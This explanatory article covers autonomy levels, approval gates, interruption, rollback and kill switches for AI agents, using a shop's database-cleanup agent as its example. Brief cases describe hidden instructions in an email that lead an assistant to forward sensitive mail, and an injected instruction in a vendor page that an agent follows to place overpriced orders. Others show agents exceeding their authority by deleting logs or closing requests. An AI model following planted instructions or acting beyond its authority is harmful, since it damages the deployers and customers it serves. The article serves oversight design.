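# Autonomy levels and kill switches for AI agents in operation

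## What are autonomy levels, and what does it mean to stop an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act as well as answer, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records. An autonomy level sets how far the agent may act without a person's decision. The deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, chooses the level and decides who may approve, interrupt, reverse or halt what the agent does. An intervention right is the authority and the technical means to do one of these things. A kill switch is the bluntest of those means, a mechanism outside the agent that halts it or cuts off what it needs to act.

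Governments disagree about how much freedom agents should have. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five countries jointly advised organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) took a more permissive position the same month. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is meant to help companies adopt agents with confidence, and acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". Whether that approach is safe depends a good deal on whether people can still stop a running agent in time.

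### The agent loop

AI agents have no agreed definition, as IMDA notes, but they are usually described as planning and acting with some independence over several steps towards a goal set by a user. In practice these steps form a loop. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, documents this loop for its coding agent, Claude Code. Its *How Claude Code works* explains that the model on its own can only produce text. A layer of software around the model, the harness, supplies the tools and manages the information it receives.

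Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes a cycle in which the model evaluates its input and requests one or more tool calls, each a single action such as running a command. The results come back as new input, and the model evaluates again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer instead of another request. If a user asks Claude Code to fix failing tests in a program, for example, it might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. Nobody writes that sequence in advance, because each step depends on the result of the one before. A single user request can set off dozens of steps.

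An online shop might use an agent to maintain its customer database by correcting addresses, merging duplicate entries and removing closed accounts. The operator, the employee who supervises the agent, asks it to clean up the duplicates. The model requests a count of the records that share an email address with another record. The harness passes the query to the database, which returns the number. This action is harmless because it changes no records and no customer's details leave the database.

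A few rounds later, the same loop can produce a request to permanently delete 12,000 records. If the shop has no backup, nobody can restore them, and some may be separate records for couples who share an email address, not duplicates. As with the count, the model outputs a request and software carries it out, so any safeguard has to come from a control around the model. The harness can hold the request back, the database can refuse it, or the operator can stop the loop between rounds.

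### Capability, permission and autonomy

Three properties of the agent, which people often confuse, determine whether the 12,000 records are deleted. Capability is what the agent can do. It needs a model that can write a working delete command and a tool that sends the command to the database. Permission is what the agent's credentials let it do. The database checks the login and accepts or rejects the command. Autonomy is what the agent may do without a person's decision. The deployer may let deletions run immediately or require approval for each one.

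OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, divides the problem in nearly the same way. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces damaging actions to excessive functionality, excessive permissions or excessive autonomy. Its main example is an assistant that summarises a user's incoming mail through an extension that can also send mail. An attacker sends a message with hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. The deployer could prevent this by using an extension that only reads mail, by using a read-only login, or by requiring the user to press "send" on every message. Excessive agency was sixth on the 2025 list, and OWASP (2026) moved it to third. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, which supports the project, called it the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly.

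The shop has the same choices. It can give the agent a tool that only searches and counts, give it a database login that can read records but not change or delete them, or have the operator confirm each deletion. The first two work even when nobody is watching, but confirmation works only if the operator reads what is on the screen.

A written instruction such as "never delete customer records" is weaker than any of these because it changes neither the tool nor the login. It can also get lost. When a long session fills the space available to the model, Claude Code summarizes the conversation, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may not survive. IMDA advises deployers to block a forbidden tool in the system itself, especially for higher-risk actions, rather than tell the agent not to use it.

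An agent's permissions also tend to stand in for the authority of the person instructing it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that has broad write access so it can install software updates. An insider from outside the IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider had no right to delete the logs. The agencies conclude that an agent's privileges "directly determine" the level of risk it can introduce. That is a little too strong, since an agent with delete rights is less dangerous if someone competent must approve each deletion. But the approval can fail on a busy day, and the agent will still have its delete rights.

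An agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as a decision for the developer. An agent that has only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has high autonomy, even though it can do very little. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback can do much more, but has low autonomy.

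Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept the distinction but argue that deployers cannot set the two independently. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances a person has to correct it, so deployers have to limit its reach to what the model can handle reliably. The same model, they note, can have read-only database access in one deployment and write access in another. They offer reasoning and two worked examples but no measurements, though their argument fits the shop well enough. The agent can count records all night without supervision, but the shop should either require approval for deletions or remove the agent's permission to make them.

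Terms vary between sources. Safin and Balta call the agent's reach "agency", and IMDA calls it "action-space"; both terms combine capability with permission. Product labels add to the confusion, since Claude Code's "permission mode" is mostly an autonomy setting. In manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs shell commands. In "accept edits" mode, it edits files without asking, though it still runs on the same computer under the same user account. Published scales of autonomy levels, most with four or five steps, differ in similar ways.

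### In the loop and on the loop

A person in the loop decides before an action happens, while a person on the loop watches the agent work and may step in. People used both phrases in the debate over robotic weapons well before anyone applied them to today's agents. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used "in the loop" for weapons that need a human command before they use force, and "on the loop" for weapons that select and attack targets themselves while an operator can override them. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), draws a similar line between semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the targets, and operator-supervised autonomous ones. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* applies the idea to AI agents in government. It gives the on-the-loop model, in which the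 system runs by itself while people observe and intervene when needed, as an example of suitable oversight.

The practical difference shows when the person does nothing. If the shop's operator goes to lunch, the deletion waits if the operator is in the loop, but goes ahead if the operator is only on the loop. A weakness of being in the loop is that people asked to approve things all day may stop looking at them. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the habit of trusting whatever an automated system proposes.

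Deployers can therefore mix the two. Safin and Balta describe a checkpoint as a pause that always occurs at a fixed step, however good the agent's work looks. The shop could put one before every deletion and leave the operator on the loop for everything else. Their alternative is escalation, where the agent itself pauses when, for example, its confidence is low or the input is ambiguous. Escalation takes less of the operator's time, but it only works if the agent notices the problem. The agent may mistake a couple who share an email address for a clear duplicate and not pause.

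A person can be on the loop in name only. Human Rights Watch counted some supervised weapons as fully autonomous because human supervision was so limited that the weapons were effectively out of the loop. An operator with a dashboard and a stop button may have similarly limited control over an agent that changes hundreds of records a minute. IMDA observes that agents decide so fast that oversight mechanisms have difficulty detecting and preventing unauthorised actions before they cause harm.

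### Four ways to intervene

An operator can approve or refuse an action before it runs. The agent must wait at a point called an approval gate until the operator allows or refuses the deletion. Many systems also let the operator correct the proposal, for instance by removing the couples from the list. Refusal prevents the harm entirely if the operator recognises it in the request.

Interrupting an agent stops its current work but leaves it ready for new instructions. In Claude Code, a user does this by pressing Escape, which cancels the running tool call. The user can also type a correction without stopping the agent, but according to Anthropic, the model reads it only after the current tool calls have finished. This delay hardly matters for a quick edit to a text file, but during a bulk deletion the correction would arrive after the last record had been deleted.

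Reversing means undoing what the agent has done. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can rewind to an earlier state. The copies cover only files. Anthropic says actions on databases and other remote systems "can't be checkpointed", so the shop would need its own backup.

Halting an AI agent ends its operation until someone starts it again. At the highest of the five autonomy levels that Feng and colleagues describe, the user's only control is an emergency off-switch. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* asks departments to keep the kill switch outside the agent and to have a recovery plan.

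The recovery plan is necessary because halting stops only the loop. The model produces no further requests and the harness makes no further tool calls, but the database stays as the last completed action left it, which may be worse than if the agent had finished. For example, if the agent merges two customer entries by deleting one and then moving its order history to the other, a halt between the two steps leaves orders that belong to no customer.

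Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems, gives overseers the power to disregard, override or reverse an output. It separately requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state", which for an agent means that it leaves no harmful half-finished work behind. The Government of Canada illustrates the difference between stopping an agent and reversing its actions with an invented case, in which an agent that should only draft replies to service requests starts closing the requests too. A one-click stop ends the closures, and employees then reopen the affected requests through a separate step that they tested beforehand.

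Safin and Balta argue that whether an action can be reversed depends on the action itself, not on who authorised it. A deletion is equally final whether or not the head of the shop approved it. However, the shop can change the action through what Safin and Balta call write staging, in which the agent only marks records for deletion and they stay in the database until someone confirms. Other actions, such as emailing an outside party or signing a contract, are hard to reverse once complete. When an action can't be fully undone, the Canadian guide recommends previews and approvals beforehand and corrections afterwards, including notices to the people affected. The shop would need to still have the addresses of the customers it deleted in order to write to them.

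### The time to harm

How long the operator has to prevent or undo harm depends on the shop's arrangements as much as on the agent. This time to harm runs from the start of a harmful course of action until the damage can no longer be prevented or undone. Suppose the deletion takes 20 seconds. Without a backup, all the records are permanently lost after 20 seconds. If the shop makes a backup every night and keeps each one for a week, the operator has about a week to restore the records, and the shop loses only the changes since the last backup. The response time runs from the same starting point until someone or something has stopped the action, including the time it takes to notice the problem. An operator who reads the activity log after lunch would be hours too late without a backup, but would still have days to restore the records with one.

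Official texts differ in how they treat time. Article 14 sets no time limit for its stop button. The Canadian guide mentions time to pause and time to fix as quick proof for managers that their guardrails work. The US Department of Defense's definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires that operators be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The same condition applies to the shop's operator and anyone else who supervises an agent, because a right to intervene is useful only if they can use it before the harm occurs.

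## How are the autonomy levels of AI agents defined?

The autonomy scales for AI agents descend from older ones for machines that share work with people. The best known of these older scales comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles remotely. The scale's ten levels describe how a person and a computer divide a decision between them. In the version engineers usually reprint, the computer offers no help at level 1, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to object before going ahead.

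Sheridan later helped to divide this single scale by function. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The online shop's agent might find and compare duplicate entries by itself while an employee picks the ones to delete. Automation would then be high for the first two functions and low for the third. The model therefore describes a system by four levels of automation, one for each function.

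SAE J3016, the standard that carmakers use for driving automation, defines six levels, from 0 to 5. The levels differ in who drives, who takes over when the system can't continue, and under what conditions the system may operate. At level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver supervises constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, but the driver must take over when asked. A level 4 car brings itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over, and a level 5 car does the same without restrictions on conditions.

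*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts this scheme to company information systems, with levels 0 to 4. A rollback to a stable state replaces the car's safe stop. At level 3, the system may carry out actions of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision. At level 4, it may also carry out highly critical actions within a bounded domain.

All these scales describe a design, and people may not behave as the design assumes. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with their colleague Kaber that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, in which case the models' predictions don't match what researchers observe in real life.

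### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents into five levels by the role the user plays. Feng, McDonald and Zhang illustrate the levels with an imaginary agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. At every level, the agent has the same model, tools and computer, and the user asks for the same help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

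At level 1 the user is the operator, which here means leading the work rather than supervising it. The user plans the research, opens the browser and chooses the reports. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code. If it proposes an action unprompted, it waits for approval. Feng and colleagues compare this level to "copilot" products.

At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two divide the tasks. The user might do the data analysis and leave the reading to the agent. They work in parallel, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.

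At level 3, the user acts as a consultant. The agent leads the planning and the work over long stretches, and asks the user for expertise and preferences, such as which areas of the literature to explore. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over or edit its output directly.

A level 4 agent contacts the user, now an approver, only when it can't proceed alone. It may need a password, or approval for an action that the user listed beforehand as requiring it. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a level 3 agent may ask the user what format the final report should have, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

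At level 5, the user is an observer who can only read the activity log or switch the agent off. The agent makes every decision and works around obstacles by itself.

The example supports the claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since one agent can operate at any of the five levels. This matters for the safety policies of AI companies, some of which set risk thresholds by what a model can complete on its own. Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that earns money unaided and a level 4 agent that cannot do so without a person's approval. If the second agent needs only a single click to succeed, the two carry similar risks.

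Other researchers use "autonomy level" to mean capability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) groups tasks by complexity and calculates an agent's success rate, SR(k), as the share of tasks it completes at complexity k. The autonomy level is the highest k at which SR(k) exceeds a chosen threshold H. Suppose an agent completes 95% of the simplest tasks, 80% of the next group and 40% of the third. Its level is 2 if H is 75%, but 1 if H is 90%. This level helps in choosing tasks to delegate, but it does not measure whether the agent waits for anyone before it acts.

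The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring their levels, which they offer only as an early sketch, also depends on capability. An evaluator first runs the agent without help. If it reaches a success threshold on all the tasks, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, then closer collaboration, and the least help that gets the agent over the threshold determines its level. If the shop's agent had no approval gates and merged records wrongly unless somebody advised it, the test would put it at level 3, although in daily use it would act and make mistakes without asking anyone. For a deployer, their design-based definition is therefore the safer guide.

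### Scales based on permission and accountability

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) write from inside ExxonMobil. They credit Feng and colleagues with a clear account of human roles, but say it lacks a procedure for assessing what an agent can do and the consequences of its mistakes. They therefore use two scales. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns results when called, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. The Allowed Autonomy Level runs from A1 to A5 and reflects how much accountability the organisation is willing to accept.

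At A1, "hands on", the agent performs one bounded task when a person calls it. At A2, "instructions on", it only advises, and people carry out the advice. At A3, "eyes on", it carries out workflows under supervision, and each action must have a person's approval, be reversible or come with some way to limit the damage. At A4, "mind on", people set goals and constraints beforehand and no longer approve the steps, even irreversible ones. At A5, "mind off", people set only policies and delegate the decisions. The company is accountable for bad advice at A2, unwanted actions at A3, flawed design at A4 and failed governance at A5.

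Reviewers first rate the agent's capability (C), which caps its permission level (A). They can then set a lower permission level if the risk is unacceptable. One of ExxonMobil's deployed systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is rated C4 because it can plan the whole job from a request to "find and fix data gaps", but it runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Another system answers engineers' questions about oil wells. Zheng and colleagues rate it C3 but keep it at A2 because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down the well.

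The two cases show that a company can apply the scales, but Zheng and colleagues report no comparison of incidents or of how consistently reviewers assign levels. They write, as Feng and colleagues also hold, that a less capable system may receive greater freedom within a tight scope. Yet the ceiling in Zheng and colleagues' table limits a C2 agent to A2, where it may not act at all. The table therefore rules out a simple program that reliably archives old records every night, even though the principle would allow it.

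In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) treats permission as something that can change from hour to hour. The levels, A0 to A4, apply only to a trading agent and are used alongside separate limits on order size, markets and delegation. In a test with a simulated broker, the agent began at A3 and could place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. Shajari then changed the market to conditions that the agent's earlier evaluation did not cover. The software cut the agent to A1, where it could only propose practice trades of up to $1,000 for someone else to approve and submit, even though its model, tools and credentials had not changed. The agent regained its authority when normal conditions returned.

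The level also depended on how much risk the owner would accept. In another test, Shajari applied two policies to the same evidence about the same agent. The cautious policy produced A1, while the tolerant one left the agent at A3, where it could place live orders of up to $5,000. These tests confirm that the software follows its rules in one simulated setting, but they do not show whether the rules would prevent losses in a real market.

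Safin and Balta keep the five user roles for autonomy and add a second scale for agency, meaning what the agent can access and change. An agent at agency level 1 works only with the text it receives. Level 2 adds local tools with no access to outside systems, and level 3 adds read-only access to those systems. At level 4 the agent can make changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records. At level 5 it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments or final submissions. Requiring approval before a payment lowers the agent's autonomy but leaves its agency at level 5, because the payment is still hard to undo.

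The choice between levels 4 and 5 can depend on the people around the agent as well as on the tool. Safin and Balta give the example of an agent that sorts incoming documents and emails them to the responsible department. They rate the emails as reversible, at level 4, partly because the staff who receive them can correct mistakes. The same tool would warrant level 5 if it emailed the public.

### What each scale sorts by

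*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares four autonomy scales, and their labels conflict. Morris and colleagues (2023) name their levels after the AI's role, so their level 2 "consultant" is the AI, whereas the level 3 "consultant" in Feng and colleagues' scale is the user. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt the levels used for driving automation and rank systems by how many tasks they perform without oversight. The OECD's four levels correspond to a human who decides alone, is in the loop, is on the loop or is out of the loop.

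| Scale | Levels | What it sorts by |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1–10 | User's role: how person and computer divide a decision |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | A range for each of four functions | Amount of automation in each function |
| SAE J3016 | 0–5 | User's role: who drives and who takes over |
| Feng and colleagues | 1–5 | User's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer |
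| Morris and colleagues | 1–5 | The AI's role, from tool to independent agent |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | 1–5 | Range of tasks performed without oversight |
| OECD | Four | User's role: whether an action waits for a person |
| Zheng and colleagues | A1–A5 | Accountability the organisation accepts |
| Shajari | A0–A4 | Permission that current evidence and policy justify |
| Safin and Balta, autonomy | 1–5 | User's role at a given step |
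| Safin and Balta, agency | 1–5 | Permission: the agent's reach and the cost of undoing its actions |
| *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* | By task complexity | Capability: the hardest tasks completed reliably |

A level therefore means little without the name of its scale. An A3 agent at ExxonMobil works under supervision and needs approval for any action that can't be reversed or contained, whereas an A3 agent on Shajari's scale places live trades on its own.

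### The shop's agent on three scales

To show the differences, the cases below change one of the shop's arrangements at a time. In every case, the agent plans its own work and looks for duplicate customer records. Its capability is probably C4 by Zheng and colleagues' criteria, since "clean up the duplicates" is much like "find and fix data gaps".

| The shop's arrangement | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Safin and Balta |
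|---|---|---|---|
| Each deletion waits for approval; deleted records are gone for good | Level 4 | A3 | Autonomy 4, agency 5 |
| Deletions run at once while the operator watches; deleted records are gone for good | Level 5 | A4 | Autonomy 5, agency 5 |
| Deletions run at once while the operator watches; the shop can restore records with one click for a week | Level 5 | A3 | Autonomy 5, agency 4 |
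| The agent has a read-only login and lists likely duplicates every night, unattended | Level 5 | A2 | Autonomy 5, agency 3 |

Only the approval gate affects the level on Feng and colleagues' scale. The last three arrangements all get the highest level, although one can destroy the customer database and another can't change any records. This is because the scale measures the user's involvement, and in all three cases the agent acts without waiting for anyone. A manager who saw only "level 5" would therefore learn nothing about the possible damage.

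Zheng and colleagues' levels more closely match the damage the agent could do. The one-click restore lowers the agent from A4 to A3, and the read-only login lowers it to A2. But A3 now covers two quite different arrangements, one with the operator in the loop and one with the operator only on the loop.

Safin and Balta's pair of numbers distinguishes all four arrangements, so it is the most informative of the three for this agent. However, it requires a second judgment, about how hard an action is to undo, on which reviewers may disagree.

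Some of these ratings are approximate. The operator watching the shop's agent can interrupt it and give it new instructions, which Feng and colleagues' level 5 does not allow. Safin and Balta borrowed the observer role but let the observer intervene, so their level 5 fits the shop better. Zheng and colleagues' A2 assumes an agent that answers requests, so an agent that runs on a nightly schedule does not quite fit it.

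### One level per agent or one per action

The level in every row of that table is based on the agent's deletions. The agent also counts records, which needs no approval under any of the four arrangements. The whole agent would be at level 4 if the shop rated it by the deletions that need approval, but at level 5 if the shop rated it by the counting. The main objection to autonomy levels is that a single number for a whole agent hides such differences.

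The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop trying to define levels of autonomy and develop a reference framework instead. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) quotes the board's 2012 report, which defines autonomy as a capability that lets "a particular action of a system" be automatic or self-governing within set boundaries. Because that definition applies to particular actions, a whole system has no single level of autonomy.

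Feng and colleagues' level 4 covers agents with different amounts of autonomy, because the user chooses which actions need approval. An agent that asks before every deletion and an agent that asks only for passwords are both at level 4. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) instead proposes a personal assistant that keeps separate autonomy settings for ten kinds of activity, including reading, writing, messaging and spending, though its user sees a single dial.

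A deployer can also keep the single number and guard against its averaging effect. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) combines Feng and colleagues' level with scores from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as data sensitivity and reversibility. An agent that scores 3 for irreversible actions and 1 on everything else averages about 1.17, well below the 1.5 needed for medium risk. The framework therefore puts any agent with at least one 3 in the high-risk tier. That includes the shop's agent, whose role-based level alone would suggest medium risk. The rule is blunt, however. Long-term memory also scores 3, so an assistant that remembers its user's preferences is in the same tier as one that irreversibly deletes customers. The shop's harmless count also stays in the same tier as the deletion.

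Defenders of levels can reply that a deployer may assign a system more than one. *ARC* (2026), a scheme for robots that shares only its abbreviation with the other ARC, has levels A0 to A5 and caps them by type of task. A robot that physically assists a person may not go above A2, and one that takes part in clinical procedures may not go above A1, however well it performs elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues expect individual workflows in their oil-well system to move up to A3 once the company can verify the results, while the rest stay at A2. Safin and Balta's document sorter works at level 5 when its classifier's confidence is high and drops to level 4 for doubtful items, which it sends to an expert.

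This reply largely answers the objection, since the fault lies in how deployers apply the scales. The shop would use level 5 for counting, level 4 for deletions and perhaps level 5 for address corrections, if the database keeps the old address. But someone has to sort the actions into classes, and Feng and colleagues concede that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential. Sorting may be even harder if the agent sends free-form commands to the database, because counts and deletions then go through the same tool, and only software that reads each command can treat them differently. Separate tools for counting and deleting would make the classes much easier to enforce.

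Harm can also build up from actions that each look minor. Shajari leaves to future work the problem of groups of agents whose individually authorised actions may combine into an unsafe result. Even a single agent could send a great many parcels astray by making 12,000 wrong address corrections in a night, and a rating of any one correction would not account for the combined harm.

A level that covers the whole agent is therefore still useful. Zheng and colleagues rate their data-repair system as a unit because its parts, each rated only C3, together plan and complete a job that none of them could do alone. They also want few levels with plain names, since lawyers and risk managers, as well as engineers, have to apply them. The shop could sensibly set one overall level as an upper limit, lower levels for particular classes of action, and an hourly cap on how many records the agent may change.

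## Who may watch, approve or halt an agent at each level?

The shop can now limit its agent's autonomy overall, by class of action and by the hour, but it still has to decide who may intervene when the agent is working within those limits. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes what the user can see and control in each of five roles. It does not cover the withdrawal of credentials or specify what happens after someone uses the off-switch. The table below follows this paper by Feng and colleagues, except where a cell or column heading is marked "inferred".

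| Level and user's role | What the operator sees | What needs approval | Who can interrupt | Who can withdraw credentials (inferred) | Who may restart after a halt (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator role | Their own work, with the agent's suggestions | Every action | The operator, who controls the whole workflow | The operator or the database administrator | The operator |
| 2, collaborator | A shared view of progress | The plan, which the operator can edit | The operator, who can take over at any time | The operator or the database administrator | The operator |
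| 3, consultant | The plan and a running document of results | The plan, which the operator reviews | The operator, who can pause the agent but may be unable to take over | The database administrator | The operator, once the cause is known |
| 4, approver | The plan, for information only, and each approval request | Actions that the operator listed beforehand, and other consequential ones | The operator or security staff (inferred) | The database administrator or security staff | The operator, if security staff agree |
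| 5, observer | An activity log | Nothing | Nobody; the operator can only switch the agent off | Security staff, at any hour | A named manager, on the advice of security staff |

The inferred columns are based on two points. An operator who has seen little of the agent's work is poorly placed to judge alone whether a restart is safe. Agents at levels 4 and 5 also run while the operator is away, so someone on duty must be able to cut off the agents' access.

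At level 1, the shop's operator looks for duplicates and asks the agent to compare two entries or draft a delete command. Nothing changes in the database until the operator approves it. At level 2, the operator and the agent divide the list, and the operator takes over if the agent starts merging the records of couples. At level 3, the agent proposes to merge all records that share an email address, and the operator can object to the plan. At level 4, the agent asks before deleting if the operator listed deletions as needing approval or if the agent recognises them as consequential. At level 5, the agent deletes the 12,000 records and the operator reads about it in the log.

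Reviewing a plan gives the shop only limited protection. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a command. For example, "Merge the duplicates and keep the newest entry" is a sensible plan, but the command might keep the oldest. If the agent asks for approval after it has already done something irreversible, the request is only a notification, because the operator can no longer prevent the action.

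Withdrawing credentials blocks further changes at the database, even if the agent keeps running. The side effects depend on whose login the agent uses. Zheng and colleagues describe ExxonMobil's data-repair system, which passes the user's identity through to every tool, making it easier to trace who asked for a repair. But if the shop's agent uses the operator's login, blocking it also locks out the operator, just when someone needs to inspect the damage. A separate login for the agent avoids this, and requests can still be traced if the log also records who gave the instruction.

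An agent that restarts after a halt can act on old approvals. Shajari gives the example of a trading order that is approved and then waits in a queue while new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit. Each approval carries the version number of the authority it relies on. The order's approval has number 41, but the current version is 42, so the software at the last step rejects the order and it needs a new approval. The shop could apply the same rule after a halt, so that deletions approved beforehand do not run when the agent restarts.

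### The chain of authority

The operator is usually not the only one who can stop an agent. If the shop's agent ran in Claude Code, the operator could interrupt it or change its permission mode. The shop's administrators could turn off auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, this also takes any running session out of auto mode. Anthropic, the model developer, can also turn auto mode off from its own servers. The infrastructure provider, such as the cloud company that hosts the database, can suspend the shop's account.

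A government can overrule everyone who may watch, approve or halt an agent. According to The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms*, the US forced Anthropic to cut off global access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two flagship models at the time.

People higher up the chain can stop more agents, but they take less account of what each one is doing. A government order could halt the shop's agent halfway through a merge, along with agents at thousands of other companies. Only the shop's own staff know enough to bring the database to a safe state. Those higher up are therefore a backup, and the shop needs a plan for a halt ordered by someone else.

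Confusion about who decides can waste the time that a right to intervene is supposed to provide. Suppose the shop's security staff notice a burst of deletions at night. The login is valid, so they assume that the operator approved the job. The operator went to bed assuming that security staff would stop anything suspicious. Either could act, but neither knows that the decision is theirs.

Sometimes nobody is assigned to watch the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees by itself. A vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows the instruction and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Every order is within the agent's limit, so none needs approval.

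*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes oversight from governance, and this case involves both. Oversight determines when an agent may proceed, pause or stop, while governance determines who authorised an action, who may question it and what can still be repaired. Oversight during operation needs a boundary on the agent's authority, a checkpoint that reflects the risk, an independent basis for judgment and the power to stop the action. The purchasing agent had only the boundary. A daily limit on total spending would have supplied a checkpoint, and a buyer who looked up the rival's price would have had independent evidence.

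Responsibility becomes harder to trace when agents instruct other agents. Feng and colleagues count an AI system as a possible user, so the "approver" at level 4 need not be a person. Darapaneni and colleagues assume, without having measured it, that each handover has a 97% probability of preserving the original intention. The probability that the intention has been lost is then about 14% after five handovers and about 26% after ten. They propose giving each agent no more authority than the one that instructed it, and checking against an independent source at least once in the chain. The shop should also make sure that one of the approvers is human.

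Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The Next Web reported that in October Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. For the shop, that means naming that person and a deputy, and giving both a stop control that works without the model's cooperation.

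### Autonomy that an agent earns

The shop can later change the level it first chooses. Under the principle of earned autonomy, people make decisions at set points, based on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. If the agent proves reliable, the deployer can relax the approval requirements. For example, the operator might move from approving each merge to checking a batch at the end of the day. IMDA names four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by the user.

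The deployer also has to be ready for the higher level. Zheng and colleagues write that the data-repair system could start at A2, where it only recommends repairs, and move to A3 as the company gains confidence and improves its ability to roll back changes. It could return to A2 if conditions worsened. Similarly, a tested backup would justify giving the shop's agent more freedom, even if the agent's error rate stayed the same.

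Establishing reliability takes a long record. Suppose the operator checks 300 merges and finds no mistakes. An agent that gets 1% of merges wrong would still produce a clean record about one time in twenty. At that rate, it would make about 120 wrong merges in a job of 12,000. A good record of counting duplicates would be even weaker evidence that the agent handles deletions reliably.

The record also applies to a particular version of the agent. Shajari argues against treating authority as a measure of maturity that only rises. An agent should not automatically keep its authority when its model, tools or memory change. Feng and colleagues similarly propose autonomy certificates. A government agency, non-profit organisation or company would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate with given tools in a given environment. Adding a tool that can change a database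 would require a renewal. No one has yet shown that such a scheme's tests predict behaviour in use, but the renewal rule is sensible for a shop that updates its agent's model.

### Balancing harm against the cost of review

Darapaneni and colleagues offer a formula for how much of an agent's work people should review. The agent takes a share *a* of its actions without review, where 0 means none and 1 means all. Reviewing one action costs *c*, and the expected harm from an unreviewed action starts at *h*. Another number, *β*, represents how errors spread, since one wrong merge can lead to others if nobody corrects it. The expected cost per action is:

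T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first part is the cost of reviews and the second is the harm from unreviewed actions. A small increase in *a* saves reviews at a rate of *c* and adds harm at a rate of h + 2βha. The total cost is lowest where these rates are equal, which gives:

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

If the result is above 1, the agent can work without review. If *h* is at least as large as the review cost *c*, people should review everything. With *β* at 1.5 and *h* at 30% of *c*, the result is 0.78, so people should review about a fifth of the actions. If *h* rises to 80% of *c*, the result falls to 0.08, and people should review nearly all of them.

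Suppose a review at the shop takes one minute and costs $0.50. One merge in 100 is wrong, and each wrong merge costs $20, so *h* is $0.20. With *β* still at 1.5, the operator should review half of the 12,000 merges. This takes 100 hours and brings the expected total to $5,100, compared with $6,000 for reviewing either everything or nothing. If a backup lowers the cost of a wrong merge to $5, then by the formula the operator should review none, and the expected total falls to $1,500. Lowering the cost of mistakes therefore saves the shop much more than choosing the best number of reviews.

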